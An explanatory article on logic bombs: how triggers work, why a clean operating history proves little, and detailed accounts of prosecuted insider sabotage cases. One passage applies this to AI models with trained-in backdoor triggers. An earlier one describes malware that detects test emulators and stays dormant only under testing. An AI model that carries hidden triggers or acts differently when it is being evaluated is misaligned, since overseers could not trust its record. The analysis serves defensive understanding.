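# Logic bombs and dormant malicious code: how they were found, and what a clean operating history proves

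## What a logic bomb is and why a clean record may not reveal it

A logic bomb is code that someone deliberately places in a program to cause harm when a set condition is met. Until then, the program works normally. The definition in *logic bomb*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, also includes intentional insertion and a specified condition. The name comes from the idea that the code explodes when some event sets it off, according to TechTarget's *logic bomb*. The person who plants it may be an insider, meaning an employee or contractor with legitimate access to the system, or an outsider who tampers with a product before it reaches its users.

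The condition is called the trigger, and the harmful action it releases is called the payload. A logic bomb whose trigger is a date or time is called a time bomb. The dormant period runs from when the code is planted until it activates or is discovered, whichever comes first.

The *Handbook of Information Security Management* gives the example of a programmer on a payroll system who adds code to erase the whole personnel file if his name is ever removed from it. The code might check for his name every night after the program calculates the pay, and let the program continue normally as long as his name is there.

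Suppose the company dismisses Marsh three years after he adds the lines. The missing name is the trigger, the erasure is the payload, and the three years are the dormant period. During that period the check still runs every night, more than a thousand times in all, and finds Marsh's name each time, so the line that erases the file never runs. Everyone receives the right pay, and the payroll log is the same as it would have been if Marsh had added nothing.

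*Difuzer* (Samhi, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines this structure formally for Android apps as a triplet (c, T, Φ), where c is a conditional statement (an "if"), T is the set of statements that run only when the condition is true, and Φ is the set that run only when it is false. T and Φ together are the guarded code. If a sensitive operation, such as reading the user's location, is entirely within T or entirely within Φ, the program contains a hidden sensitive operation. The operation is suspicious if it is out of place, as it would be if a calculator rather than a navigation app asked for the user's location. It is a logic bomb only if the sensitive behaviour includes malicious code. In Marsh's case, c checks whether he is on the list, T is empty, and Φ contains the erasure.

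Most of that definition, though not its last step, concerns the program's structure. An honest payroll program might also erase records when a name leaves the list, because a data-retention rule requires it, and its conditional statement would look much like Marsh's. Samhi and colleagues point out that one app may contain hundreds or thousands of conditional statements, that most hidden sensitive operations are legitimate, and that nobody has a formal definition of malicious behaviour to check them against. The general problem is also undecidable, so no procedure can give the right answer for every possible program.

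A backdoor is closely related to a logic bomb. It is a hidden function that gives access or special behaviour to anyone who knows the trigger. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) calls it a trapdoor and gives the example of a cash machine. The machine's program should compare the PIN on the card with the PIN that the customer types. A dishonest programmer adds "or the customer types 9999", so 9999 works with every card. The two terms overlap because a secret signal can release a destructive payload as well as open an account. Usually, though, a logic bomb does damage, while a backdoor gives its owner repeated access.

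Some faults wait for a rare date although nobody planted them. The Y2K bug, for example, made programs that stored years as two digits mishandle the year 2000. *Computer Network Defense Through Radial Wave Functions* (2016) follows the textbook authors Goodrich and Tamassia, who do not count this bug as a logic bomb because no one meant harm by it. Intent matters in practice because a person who means harm can pick a condition that testers are unlikely to meet.

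### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger can be almost any condition a program can check. Most examples in the literature fall into four kinds, which differ in whether ordinary use could set them off.

The simplest trigger is a date. According to a 2009 manual for mainframe users from the software company CA, it is also the most common, because business computing depends on billing cycles and month-end closings, so routines that check the date run constantly and code placed inside them is sure to run too. *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detector for Android Apps* (2021) describes a phone app that turns harmful two weeks after installation. Ordinary use will certainly set off a date trigger if the system is still running on the day, but no amount of use will set it off earlier, so a million transactions in the week before are no better evidence than ten. A tester can move the clock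 forward. This works if the condition is "on or after this date" but will probably miss a condition that names a single day.

MITRE's *CWE-511*, the entry for logic and time bombs in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists counters and random number generators as triggers alongside dates. A counter works much like a date trigger. A random trigger fits none of the four kinds well, and a clean record is some evidence against one, since each run would have had some chance of setting it off.

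Marsh's code is of a second kind, which runs when something expected is missing. CA describes a variant in which the author must submit a certain transaction from time to time, and the payload runs if the author leaves or otherwise cannot submit it. The kill switch that a developer planted at the manufacturer Eaton also depended on his continued presence. Ordinary use of the payroll program could not set off Marsh's code while he kept his job, but a manager could set it off any day by removing his name, without knowing that the program checked for it. The company collected the program's entire clean record while Marsh was employed, the one condition that kept the payload from running.

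Other triggers depend on a feature of the machine or the place. *TriggerZoo* (2022), a dataset of Android apps with logic bombs inserted automatically, gives the example of code that takes a photograph and sends it away only if the phone's network is Russian and the phone has at least two cameras. CA mentions a payload that waits until the payroll file lists a certain number of employees, so the program runs normally in a small company and fails when the company grows. CA also counts copy protection, where a program tests whether it is running from its original diskette, and on that basis names the software industry as the main developer of logic bombs. That stretches the term, at least where the buyer knows about the test. Ordinary use sets off such a trigger at once, but only on a machine that matches, so ten thousand trouble-free installations in Brazil are no evidence of how the code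 will behave on a phone in Russia.

Logic bombs often check whether they are running on a tester's machine. Samhi and colleagues found an app that checked whether the device model was an emulator, a simulated phone that analysts use to observe suspicious programs safely. The app shut down on an emulator but went on to its malicious activity on a real phone. The usual worry is that malicious code will stay dormant in ordinary use, but this app would stay dormant only in the safety test. It could detect emulators because test environments commonly return default values when a program checks its surroundings.

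The remaining kind of trigger is a signal from the author. *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detector for Android Apps* gives the example of an "SMS-bomb", which is activated by a text message and could serve its author as a backdoor to steal data. Ordinary use will practically never produce a long secret signal, however many years the system runs, but it could produce a short one by accident. A customer at Landwehr's cash machine could type 9999 by mistake, and the machine would accept it. She would probably assume that she had typed her own PIN correctly, and the bank would record a normal withdrawal.

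An author can also combine conditions, such as the country and camera count in the Russian example. Each added condition makes it less likely that testing or a day's normal operation will meet all of them at once.

### The inference from a clean record

People often infer that a system that has run for months without doing harm can be trusted to keep running without harm. They are using the system's operating history, the record of how it has behaved in real use, as evidence about its future behavior.

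People have decent reasons for relying on a clean record. With software, the alternative is to read the code. Landwehr and colleagues thought that careful examination could reveal most flaws in source code, including planted ones. But they added that much software never gets such a review, that purchasers often do not receive the source code, and that those who do seldom have the resources to search it for malicious lines. A programmer who knows how the reviewers work may also be able to disguise what he adds. The *Handbook of Information Security Management* says that designers cannot practicably prove that a system does nothing beyond its specification. An operating history takes almost no effort to obtain by comparison, and it shows how the software behaved in real use, which no test quite reproduces.

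A company cannot watch its supplier's programmers at work, so it asks how earlier deliveries turned out and who else uses the product. It uses the same reasoning to decide which staff get access, giving the administrator's password to an employee who has handled the payroll honestly for ten years. Landwehr and colleagues suggested that, if most serious flaws turned out to be malicious, hiring more trustworthy programmers might do more good than extra code review. That may well be right, but an employer judges trustworthiness largely from a person's record, so it would still be relying on an inference from a clean history.

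Much of this reliance is unconsidered. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence" and note that the acceptance may be written into a contract, or may be implicit, unthinking or even unwilling, because there is no alternative. They define dependability as the ability to deliver service that can *justifiably* be trusted. A long period without trouble reliably leads people to accept their dependence on a system, but whether it justifies their trust depends on what could have gone wrong during that period and whether anyone would have noticed.

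A clean record often provides a good deal of evidence about accidental faults. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until some input, its activation pattern, makes it produce an error. Nobody chooses the activation pattern of an ordinary bug, so heavy and varied use tends to trigger the common bugs, and programmers then fix them. Even so, a clean record can miss accidental faults, because those that remain in large programs mostly depend on rare combinations of circumstances. Marsh, by contrast, knew what a normal night looked like on the payroll system and deliberately picked a condition that no normal night would meet.

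A clean record also means only that nobody noticed harm, and some may still have occurred. CA lists payloads that corrupt random bytes of data to imitate failing hardware, and MITRE lists payloads that slow the system down. Staff could tolerate either problem for a long time, believing the disks were at fault.

To detect malicious code, MITRE recommends running the program live, recording which parts of the code execute, and closely inspecting the parts that do not. In the payroll system, the unexecuted parts would include Marsh's erasing line, along with every error handler and year-end routine that had not been needed. Someone would still have to inspect all of that code, but the record would have narrowed the search.

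People draw the same inference about AI models in service. Suppose a company has used a model to answer customers' letters for six months without incident, and a manager proposes letting it issue refunds as well. Relying on the record means assuming that issuing refunds is enough like answering letters, and that no input missing from those letters would make the model behave quite differently. The second assumption can be false. Researchers have built backdoored models, which are trained to behave differently when a trigger appears in their input, and an attacker could do the same. Such a model need not contain any line of code like Marsh's for a reviewer to find, because its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted in training, and MITRE's advice about unexecuted code has no obvious counterpart there. The record also covers only one version of the model. When the supplier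 replaces that version, the company may go on counting the months as if nothing had changed, as people also do with ordinary software updates.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Nobody has a good count of logic bombs. A computer-crime manual from the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs, dating from around the end of the 1980s, stated that no valid, representative statistics on computer crime existed. Victims tried to deny their losses, and discovery often began with an accident or a customer's complaint. Reporting has changed since then, but logic bombs that never went off and that nobody found will always be missing from any count.

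Prosecutions are the most detailed source. Court files can establish who planted the code, when, what the trigger was and how it came to light. One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that a clean record rules out planted code, but it cannot show how often systems with clean records contain it. Studies that pool many incidents can show patterns, such as who tends to notice the code and at what stage, though they too cover only cases that were discovered. Independent analysts can take apart malware and tampered products and read the trigger directly, even if it never fired, which court files often don't allow.

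Experiments come closest to showing how much malicious code goes undetected. Researchers who plant the code themselves know where it is and can count how many planted items a reviewer or detection tool missed. *TriggerZoo* is meant for such tests, and researchers can run similar ones on AI systems using backdoored models. But code that a researcher plants, or that a program inserts automatically, may not resemble what a determined insider would write.

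Statistical methods can quantify how strongly a given period without failures supports a low failure rate, but they assume that future conditions will resemble past ones. Someone who plants a logic bomb usually intends it to go off when conditions differ from those in the record.

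## Prosecuted cases in which the code went off

American courts have convicted at least five insiders whose planted code caused damage. They are Donald Burleson in Texas (1985), Timothy Lloyd at Omega Engineering (1996), Roger Duronio at UBS PaineWebber (2002), Mittesh Das, who ran a pay system for the US Army Reserve (2014), and Davis Lu at the manufacturer Eaton (2019). Lloyd's case is the best documented. An expert later re-ran the attack on a copy of the server, one date at a time, which showed how much a normal day on that server proved about whether it was safe.

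### Timothy Lloyd and the Omega file server

Omega made industrial measuring instruments for customers including NASA and the US Navy. The machines at its plant in Bridgeport, New Jersey, ran on computer programs stored on the plant's network. Lloyd, who joined in 1985, had become the plant's only network administrator. According to *United States of America v. Timothy Lloyd* (Sloviter, 2001), the federal appeals court's opinion in the case, Lloyd installed a new network in September 1995 that put all the company's information on one central file server. He also made the backups, and the prosecution said nobody supervised that work.

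By then he was on bad terms with some of his colleagues. Prosecution witnesses said he had shoved people in the hallways, and Omega had moved him out of a supervisor's post in May 1995. It dismissed him on 10 July 1996, and he left the building under escort.

The server went on working for three weeks. On the morning of 31 July the first worker to arrive started it as he always did. The journalist Gaudin (2000), in *Case Study of Insider Sabotage*, reports that a message came up about fixing a section of the server, and that the server then crashed. More than 1,200 programs had gone. The plant manager, James Ferguson, looked for the backup tape and could not find it. He tried the individual workstations and found no copies there either. According to the prosecution, this was because Lloyd had told staff in late June to save everything to the server and keep no backups of their own. (Two former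 employees testified that they had kept copies on floppy disks anyway, and that their machines carried on.)

The rest of the plant kept running for days or weeks on whatever programs the machines had loaded on 30 July, until it ran out of raw materials or had more stock than it could use. The losses came to more than $10 million. Computerworld's *Computer saboteur sentenced to federal prison* also reports $2 million in reprogramming costs and 80 layoffs.

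About a week after the crash, Omega hired Ontrack, a data-recovery firm, whose engineers tried to recover the files from an exact copy of the server's disk but gave up after some months. Somebody had purged the files as well as deleting them, which one engineer told the jury was like shredding the contents of a waste bin and throwing the pieces in the air. Greg Olson, the firm's head of data recovery, then searched the copy for the cause of the crash.

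Olson searched the disk for words common in deletion commands and pieced together six lines from the fragments. The first line contained a date, 30 July 1996. The others logged in through an account that had full rights and no password, ran a program against every file on the server, and purged whatever it deleted. The program was not a normal part of the network software, so Olson copied 670 programs off the disk and tried each one to find it. It appeared to be a standard Microsoft deletion tool that someone had altered to display "fixing" instead of "deleting".

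Next he set up a copy of the server with a workstation attached and logged in with the clock set to 1 January, 30 April, 29 July and 30 July 1996. Nothing unusual happened on any of those dates. When he set the clock to 31 July and logged in, the server deleted everything while the screen reported repairs. Any log-on after 30 July triggered the deletion.

Olson's four uneventful log-ons, and the staff's log-ons on every working day up to 30 July, looked just like log-ons to a server with no bomb. Since the code would run on any later date, anyone who copied the server in early July and set the copy's clock a month ahead would have seen the bomb go off. Gaudin writes that nobody at Omega checked the server before Lloyd left or afterwards.

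The server's record was also less clean than it looked, because the payload had already run on it while everyone at Omega thought it was working normally. Olson found three similar programs on the disk, dated 21 February, 21 April and 30 May. The first two differed from the final code in one line, which pointed the deletion at a test folder that might have held as little as one word. The third was the same as the code that later destroyed the server. After the verdict, the U.S. Department of Justice said that the tests had succeeded, that Lloyd had been able to restore the data, and that the company had been unaware of it all. None of the accounts says outright that the whole server went down on 30 May and came back the same evening, though the program would have taken it down if Lloyd ran it as written.

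Olson testified that the bomb was in place before 21 February, which would make the dormant period more than five months if the trial versions are counted. On the prosecution's theory, Lloyd had no access after his dismissal, so the finished version must have been in place by 10 July, at least three weeks before it ran. If it was the May version, it had been dormant for two months.

### How investigators tied the code to Lloyd

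Omega called in the Secret Service on 12 August. Agents searched Lloyd's house on 23 August according to Sloviter, or 21 August according to Gaudin, and took about 700 items, including two of the missing backup tapes. One tape had Lloyd's name on it and the date 1 July, the day he had taken out the company's tape. Someone had erased both by reformatting them, and Gaudin says this happened the day before Ferguson came to the house to ask for them.

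The tapes were suspicious but did not explain the crash. Olson found the six lines of code in February 1997, more than six months after the crash. William Hoffman, the agent on the case, said the government had not proved sabotage before that. Olson then searched the drives from the house and found the same six lines on one of them, alongside Lloyd's personal letters and checkbook software.

The prosecution also matched the three test dates to Lloyd's time cards. The Justice Department said that he had stayed late on exactly those evenings. Sloviter, summarizing the testimony, wrote that he had stayed late on those days or a few days earlier, perhaps because 21 April 1996 was a Sunday. The time cards are therefore weaker evidence than the drive, though they support the same conclusion.

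Lloyd's lawyers called ten witnesses and argued that the deletion was an accident or another employee's doing. They said he could not have done it after 10 July because he had no direct access, and had no reason to do it before then because his dismissal came without warning. Nine former employees said they had never had trouble with him. In February 1996 Omega had given him a rise and rated his work 7 out of 10, and Ferguson had warmly recommended him to a prospective employer, though he disowned the recommendation at the trial.

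The defence's strongest point was access. The prosecution claimed that only Lloyd had full rights on the server, but several of its own witnesses contradicted this in cross-examination. One conceded that at least seven employees had such rights. A man who had helped to install the network said that everyone who logged on had them. If he was right, much of the workforce could have planted the code, and the access argument proves very little. But the defence did not challenge the match with Lloyd's own drive, which lax access controls do not explain.

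Sloviter also counts against Lloyd a remark he made on 31 July, the day of the crash. He told the firm that was hiring him that "everybody's job at Omega is in jeopardy". But he was discussing a friend who still worked at Omega and was applying to the same firm, and the friend could have told him about the crash.

In May 2000, after twelve hours of deliberation over three days, the jury convicted Lloyd of computer sabotage and acquitted him of transporting stolen goods. Three days later a juror telephoned the court. Over the weekend she had seen a television report about the Love Bug, a virus that spread by e-mail, and it had made her think that Lloyd could have set off the bomb remotely. The trial judge, William Walls, granted a new trial, but the appeals court reversed him in October 2001 and reinstated the conviction. It held that the judge should not have questioned the juror about her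 reasoning, and that the report was irrelevant because nobody had alleged a remote attack. The appeal judges called the evidence strong, but they were deciding whether a news report had tainted the jury and did not re-examine Olson's work.

Walls sentenced Lloyd to 41 months in prison and ordered him to pay over $2 million in restitution. Lloyd has maintained his innocence, and his lawyer said he would appeal the sentence.

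### Roger Duronio and a thousand machines at once

Lloyd destroyed one server, whereas Roger Duronio, a systems administrator at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber in Weehawken, New Jersey, put his code on about a thousand computers in branch offices around the country. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Disgruntled UBS PaineWebber Employee Charged with Allegedly Unleashing “Logic Bomb”* (2002) summarises the indictment, which alleges that he built the program between about November 2001 and February 2002. The summary gives no separate date for copying it to the branches. He resigned on 22 February. The program began deleting files at 9:30 a.m. on Monday 4 March, when the New York stock market opened.

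The department does not state what triggered the code, but it says that the code went off as Duronio had planned, and the fixed hour suggests that the trigger was a date and time. The code lay dormant for at least ten days, if UBS closed his access when he resigned, and its earliest parts may have done so for as long as four months.

The 2002 release and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former UBS Computer Systems Manager Gets 97 Months for Unleashing “Logic Bomb”* (2006) are both slightly inconsistent about the number of machines. Each says that he planted the code on "some 1,000" of about 1,500 networked computers, and later that it deleted files on "over 1,000".

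The 1,500 machines come close to a natural experiment. Roughly two thirds of them held the code and one third did not, and neither release mentions any difference between the two groups before that Monday morning. The code was set to go off at the same minute on every machine that held it, so in February a thousand trouble-free computers were no better evidence of safety than one.

Some of the evidence against Duronio came from outside the network. In February and March he had spent $21,762 on 318 put options on the shares of UBS's parent company. A put option is the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a set date, so it gains value if the share price falls. His expired on 15 March, so he needed the price to drop within days. One broker testified that Duronio insisted on the bet against the broker's advice. Another said that Duronio came in angry on the day he resigned and said something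 like "God knows what I can do to get even". The share price held steady, and he lost his whole investment, which was $23,000 according to the 2006 release.

The government's expert testified that Duronio's user account had created, modified and distributed the code, and the department reports a direct link to his home computer. Someone else could have used his account at work, but it is harder to explain why he was betting on a collapse in the week that it came. According to the trial testimony, his motive was a bonus of $32,500 when he had expected $50,000.

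A jury convicted him of securities fraud and computer fraud in July 2006 and acquitted him on two counts of mail fraud. The judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison, the top of the guideline range, and ordered $3.1 million in restitution. UBS had spent more than $3 million assessing and repairing the damage.

### Davis Lu's kill switch

Davis Lu's kill switch did not depend on a date. Lu had been a software developer since 2007 at a company in Beachwood, Ohio. The Justice Department does not name the company, but The Hacker News, citing Cleveland.com, identifies it as Eaton. After a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and system access, Lu began to sabotage the company's systems.

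Much of what he did was never dormant. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, by 4 August 2019 he had introduced code that kept starting new tasks on the company's servers without ending any, until the servers crashed or hung. He also deleted his colleagues' profile files. People at Eaton could see that something was wrong, even if they didn't know the cause.

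Lu's separate kill switch checked whether his account was still enabled in Active Directory, the company's central list of users, and would lock everyone out if it wasn't. He named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". When the company put him on leave and asked for his laptop on 9 September 2019, the kill switch activated and affected thousands of users around the world.

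Like Marsh's payroll code, it could not go off while its author's account was active, however much people used the system. Eaton set it off by disabling the account, an ordinary precaution against an employee the company no longer trusts. Eaton could in principle have disabled the account on a test copy of the system first, but few companies run such a test before suspending someone.

The department lists the kill switch under 4 August but doesn't say when he added each part of the code. If he added the kill switch with the rest of the code, it was dormant for at least 36 days.

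Eaton's record in those weeks was not clean, but the crashes were direct evidence only of the loops. If an engineer had repaired the loops in August and done nothing more, the crashes would have stopped, and the servers would have looked healthy with the kill switch still in place. According to a court filing cited in the news report *Developer gets 4 years for activating network “kill switch”*, Eaton traced the loops to a computer using Lu's user ID. This led the company to a server that only Lu could access, which held the rest of the malicious code, and so it discovered the kill switch.

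The code's name contained Lu's initials, and he had searched the internet for, among other things, how to hide processes and delete files quickly. Both probably hurt his defence. A jury convicted him in March 2025. He asked for a new trial, complaining of surprise evidence, and for a delay to his sentencing, but on 21 August 2025 the court sentenced him to four years in prison and three of supervised release. The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Reports from the week of the sentence do not mention an appeal.

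### Burleson and Das

Donald Burleson's case is the oldest of the five and the least certain. He was a senior programmer and the computer security officer at USPA, a Fort Worth company with about 450 agents who earned monthly commissions. USPA fired him on Thursday 19 September 1985. On Saturday morning, staff checked the preliminary commission payroll and found records missing. *Burleson v. State* (Justice Hill, 1991), the Texas appeal opinion that upheld his conviction, puts the loss at about 160,000 of some 400,000 records. Texas Monthly's *Search and Destroy* gives 168,000.

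Someone had created the programs that deleted the records between 2 and 4 September, starting on the Labor Day holiday, so they had been on the system for about 17 days. What triggered them is less clear. In Hill's account, an intruder in the building set them off by entering instructions at 3:37 that Saturday morning, in which case the trigger was a person's command. Texas Monthly describes the prosecution's fuller version, in which everyday programs repeatedly called a hidden one that checked the date and deleted the records whenever the commission payroll was due. That would be a time bomb with a monthly payload. Two days later the whole computer shut down for four hours, and a colleague, Duane Benson, testified that Burleson had admitted planting the program responsible for that too.

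Benson had led the investigation himself. He had a junior programmer list every program created in the past month, about 250 of them, and the staff could account for all but eighteen. Those eighteen all dated from the Labor Day holiday, and the computer's logs linked them to Burleson's terminal and account. The search method was sensible, but Benson was a poor choice to run it. He had written the payroll system that the attack hit, and he had lied about having a degree. Texas Monthly thought he was the only other person there with the skill to carry out the attack. A defence expert then edited 2,000 entries from another company's log, which he said took him five minutes, so that they showed the judge and both lawyers working at a terminal in Dallas when they were really in court.

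Burleson was convicted because of his false alibi. He produced a credit-card receipt for a tyre repair out of town on 3 September 1985, but the prosecution showed that Texaco had not printed that form until October 1987. He got seven years' probation and had to pay $11,800. One juror told Texas Monthly that the state hadn't really proved anything and that, without the lie, the juror would have voted to acquit. The magazine's writer thought Burleson probably did it but that the state had failed to prove it.

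From 2012, Mittesh Das was the subcontractor with lead responsibility for a system that handled pay and personnel records for nearly 200,000 Army reservists. The Army then gave the contract to another company, which took over on 24 November 2014. According to the indictment, as reported in Army Times' *Contractor charged with damaging Reserve pay software* (2016), Das transmitted the malicious code between about 21 and 23 November. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Georgia Man Sentenced for Compromising U.S. Army Computer Program* says that the code began to take effect the day after the handover and grew steadily more destructive. It does not state what triggered the code, though the timing suggests a date.

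Das's code was therefore dormant for only two to four days. Any clean record from before the code was added came from an earlier version of the software. Staff found the suspicious code through ordinary troubleshooting once the faults began. ITPro's *IT contractor guilty of interfering with US Army database* reports that pay arrived 17 days late on average.

The Army removed the code, restored the data and had the entire system reviewed for anything else that Das might have left, rather than assuming that the parts that still worked were safe. The labour cost about $2.6 million. In September 2018, a judge sentenced Das to 24 months in prison and ordered him to pay $1.5 million.

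### What criminal records establish well and badly

A criminal trial is a good way to find out who planted a piece of code, because the defense has every reason to attack the prosecution's evidence. Attribution is firmest when it rests on evidence the suspect could not easily blame on a colleague with his password, such as a drive full of his own letters or orders he placed with his broker. The case against Burleson was much weaker because nearly all the evidence came from the victim's own logs, and the man who interpreted them was a possible suspect.

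The records also usually give the day the code activated, and sometimes the minute. They tend to give only a latest date for when it was planted, because a prosecutor has to show that the defendant planted it while he had access, but not on which day. Much of the evidence for that timing comes from file dates, which an administrator can change. Lloyd's prosecutor felt he had to address this, and asked the jury who else could have sat beside Lloyd and altered dates without his noticing.

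The records are close to useless for estimating how common logic bombs are. Victims often keep quiet because they fear publicity, according to Texas Monthly, and at the time of Lloyd's case the federal sabotage law applied only when damage exceeded $5,000 in a year. Gaudin quotes an analyst who thought there might be as many as fifty unreported or undetected insider attacks for every one reported, but the analyst gives no method and was talking about insider attacks of every kind. Even an exact count of logic bombs would not give a rate, because nobody has counted the systems that ran just as quietly with nothing hidden in them.

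The prosecuted cases are probably unrepresentative in other ways. All five men had lost a job, a contract or some standing at work. That may be typical of people who plant logic bombs, but it may also be because victims suspect such people first. Omega's managers thought of Lloyd immediately, and USPA's assumed it was Burleson on the first day. A contented employee who planted a logic bomb and stayed in his job would have been a less obvious suspect. The prosecution believed that part of Burleson's program would erase itself after each run, and someone whose code erased itself completely might never be prosecuted.

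In all five cases, too, the first visible sign of the dormant code was its payload. This is partly because the section covers only cases in which the code went off. Colleagues of two other insiders, Yung-Hsun Lin and Rajendra Makwana, found the malicious code before it did any damage. Where the records give only a latest possible planting date, the dormant period given below is a minimum.

| Case | Planting date | Trigger | Dormant period | First visible sign |
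|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burleson, USPA | 2–4 September 1985 | Instructions entered at 3:37 a.m. on 21 September (Hill), or the payroll date (Texas Monthly) | About 17 days | Payroll records missing |
| Lloyd, Omega | Before 21 February 1996; finished version by 10 July | First log-on after 30 July 1996 | Over five months; at least three weeks for the finished version | Server failed to start on 31 July |
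| Duronio, UBS PaineWebber | Between about November 2001 and February 2002 | Probably date and time: 4 March 2002, 9:30 a.m. | Ten days to about four months | Files vanishing on about 1,000 computers |
| Das, US Army Reserve | About 21–23 November 2014 | Not stated; probably a date | Two to four days | Unusual faults in the pay system |
| Lu, Eaton | By 4 August 2019 | His user account being disabled | At least 36 days | Users locked out on 9 September (his other code had caused crashes earlier) |

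## Prosecuted cases in which the code was found early or its effects were misread

American courts have also convicted insiders whose code never did its damage, or did it without anyone recognising the cause at first. In three of the five cases below, colleagues found the program before it could destroy anything. In another, people mistook the program for ordinary faulty software. In the last, the program fixed lottery draws for years while appearing to work perfectly.

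### Yung-Hsun Lin's birthday

Medco Health Solutions, a New Jersey company, administered prescription-drug plans and kept its customers' records on about 70 servers. Pharmacists routinely checked one database for conflicts between a patient's prescribed drugs before dispensing them. Yung-Hsun Lin was one of the servers' administrators. In September 2003, soon after Medco separated from its parent company, Merck, he and others exchanged e-mails about coming layoffs.

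The dates below come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2006), and Lin later pleaded guilty. On 3 October 2003 he altered some of the servers' scripts (short programs that automate routine work) and added new code. The changes would delete almost everything on the servers, including the drug-conflict database. One of the new scripts would start the deletion on 23 April 2004, his birthday. Three days after he planted the code, Medco laid off four administrators but kept Lin. He left the code in place anyway and edited the triggering script in November.

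The code triggered on 23 April, but its payload failed because of a mistake Lin had made. Nobody else at Medco seems to have noticed. Lin corrected the mistake between 20 and 22 September, and the deletion was now due on 23 April 2005. Around 1 January 2005, another administrator investigating a system error found the code inside other scripts, and Medco's security staff disabled it.

The dormant period is best counted as the 456 days, or about 15 months, from 3 October 2003 to 1 January 2005. This includes the time after the failed attempt, because the payload had not run and the code was still hidden. A stricter reading might end the period at that attempt, after 203 days, since the trigger condition had been met. *Former Systems Administrator Gets 30 Months in Prison for Planting "Logic Bomb"* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2008) dates the planting to 2 October, which would make the period one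 day longer.

After Lin's failed attempt, Medco's servers had passed his trigger date unharmed but still contained his bomb. A full year of operation, which takes a server through every calendar date, is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem that the server contains no date-triggered bomb. In early 2004, the test that exposed Lloyd's code at Omega, moving the clock forward on a copy, would have missed Lin's bomb, because the copy would have contained the same mistake. By the end of September, that result would also have been out of date, because Lin had changed the program.

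Lin presumably knew what had happened in April, because he went back and fixed the code, but his employer learned nothing from the event. Lloyd had likewise learned from tests that his employer did not notice.

Medco escaped largely because of the mistake in the code, which saved the data in April 2004 and gave the staff eight more months to find the script. The indictment does not identify the system error that led the colleague to it. If Lin's own edits caused that error, the servers' behaviour did contain an indirect clue. Even so, the error only gave someone a reason to read the scripts, and reading them revealed the bomb. The U.S. Attorney's Office said the code was disguised to make it hard to find.

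A judge sentenced Lin to 30 months in prison in January 2008 and ordered him to pay Medco $81,200. He had never lost his job, so a company that looked only for sabotage by aggrieved former employees would have missed him.

### Chance finds at Fannie Mae and General Dynamics

Rajendra Makwana worked as a contract engineer at a data centre in Urbana, Maryland, belonging to the mortgage finance company Fannie Mae. In mid-October 2008 he wrote a script that changed settings on the company's servers without his supervisor's permission, apparently with no ill intent. Fannie Mae dismissed him for it early in the afternoon of 24 October. It asked him to return his badge and laptop by the end of the day but did not revoke his computer access until late that evening.

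According to *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Jessica Nye's sworn statement, Makwana logged in with full rights at 2:53 p.m. He put a set of destructive programs on a development server, where engineers write and test code. He added the lines that would call them to a legitimate script on a production server, one of the machines that did the company's real work. That script ran every morning at nine to check that two connections to the company's data storage were working. Makwana put his lines at the bottom, after about a page of blank lines. Anyone who opened the file would have seen the storage check, then empty space, and probably stopped there.

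The added code started every morning along with the check. It apparently fetched a small program from the development server, and that program stopped unless the date was 31 January 2009. On that day it would have fetched the other programs. They would have switched off monitoring alerts for 61 minutes, blocked log-ins and cleared the logs, including the record of Makwana's session. An engineer who tried to log in would have seen the words "Server Graveyard". The programs would then have overwritten the data on about 4,000 servers with zeros and turned the machines off.

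On 29 October, five days after the code was planted, a senior engineer found it when he scrolled to the bottom of the script. Nye writes that he did so "only by chance", and the security writer Schneier, in *Thwarting an Internal Hacker*, agrees that it seems to have been pure luck. The code was set to trigger 99 days after it was planted. If the engineer had not found it, it would have started and stopped on 98 mornings while the storage check worked normally.

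If Nye's description is right, one server began copying a small file from another on the mornings after 24 October, and the transfer may have left an entry in a log. But servers copy files all day, and it is hard to see why anyone would have picked out that entry without already suspecting something.

Once Fannie Mae's engineers had the script, they restored copies of the servers from 21 and 25 October. The directory holding Makwana's programs was in the later copy but not the earlier one. The engineers also checked all 4,000 servers and every legitimate script twice for further malicious code, although all the machines were running well.

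A jury convicted Makwana on 4 October 2010. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Fannie Mae Computer Intruder Sentenced to Over 3 Years in Prison* (2010) reports that he was sentenced on 17 December to 41 months in prison and three years of supervised release. The Associated Press report in CBS News' *Man Who Tried To Install Computer Virus Sentenced* (2010) gives the same prison term. Lloyd's sentence was no heavier than Makwana's, although Lloyd's bomb had gone off.

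A similar find had saved data at the defence contractor General Dynamics in 1991. Michael Lauffenburger was the main designer of a record-keeping program for the Atlas rocket and had unlimited access to its files. *Defense Firm Uncovers Computer 'Logic Bomb'* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reports that the indictment accused him of writing a program called Cleanup in March. He resigned four days later. Starting at 6 p.m. on Friday 24 May, at the beginning of a holiday weekend, Cleanup would delete a database of rocket parts and a set of programs that the company used to answer government requests, and then delete itself.

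Another programmer found Cleanup by accident and disarmed it. The Los Angeles Times, reporting the indictment that June, dated the discovery to April, while Stars and Stripes (1992) dated it to early May. Either way, the code had been dormant for no more than about ten weeks and was found at most eight weeks before it was due to run. Lauffenburger pleaded guilty in November to attempted computer tampering. His sentence included three years' probation and 200 hours of community service.

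Investigators believed that Lauffenburger wanted General Dynamics to rehire him, at a higher rate, to reconstruct the data his program would destroy. If the plan had worked, the company would have lost a good deal of data and had no malicious program to examine. It might well have blamed a technical fault and asked him for help.

### David Tinley's repairs

David Tinley, a contract employee who wrote programs at a Siemens office in Monroeville, Pennsylvania, got the repair work that Lauffenburger had hoped for. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019), from about 2014 until about 13 May 2016 he planted logic bombs that made the programs malfunction after a certain date. Siemens did not know the cause and had him fix the programs.

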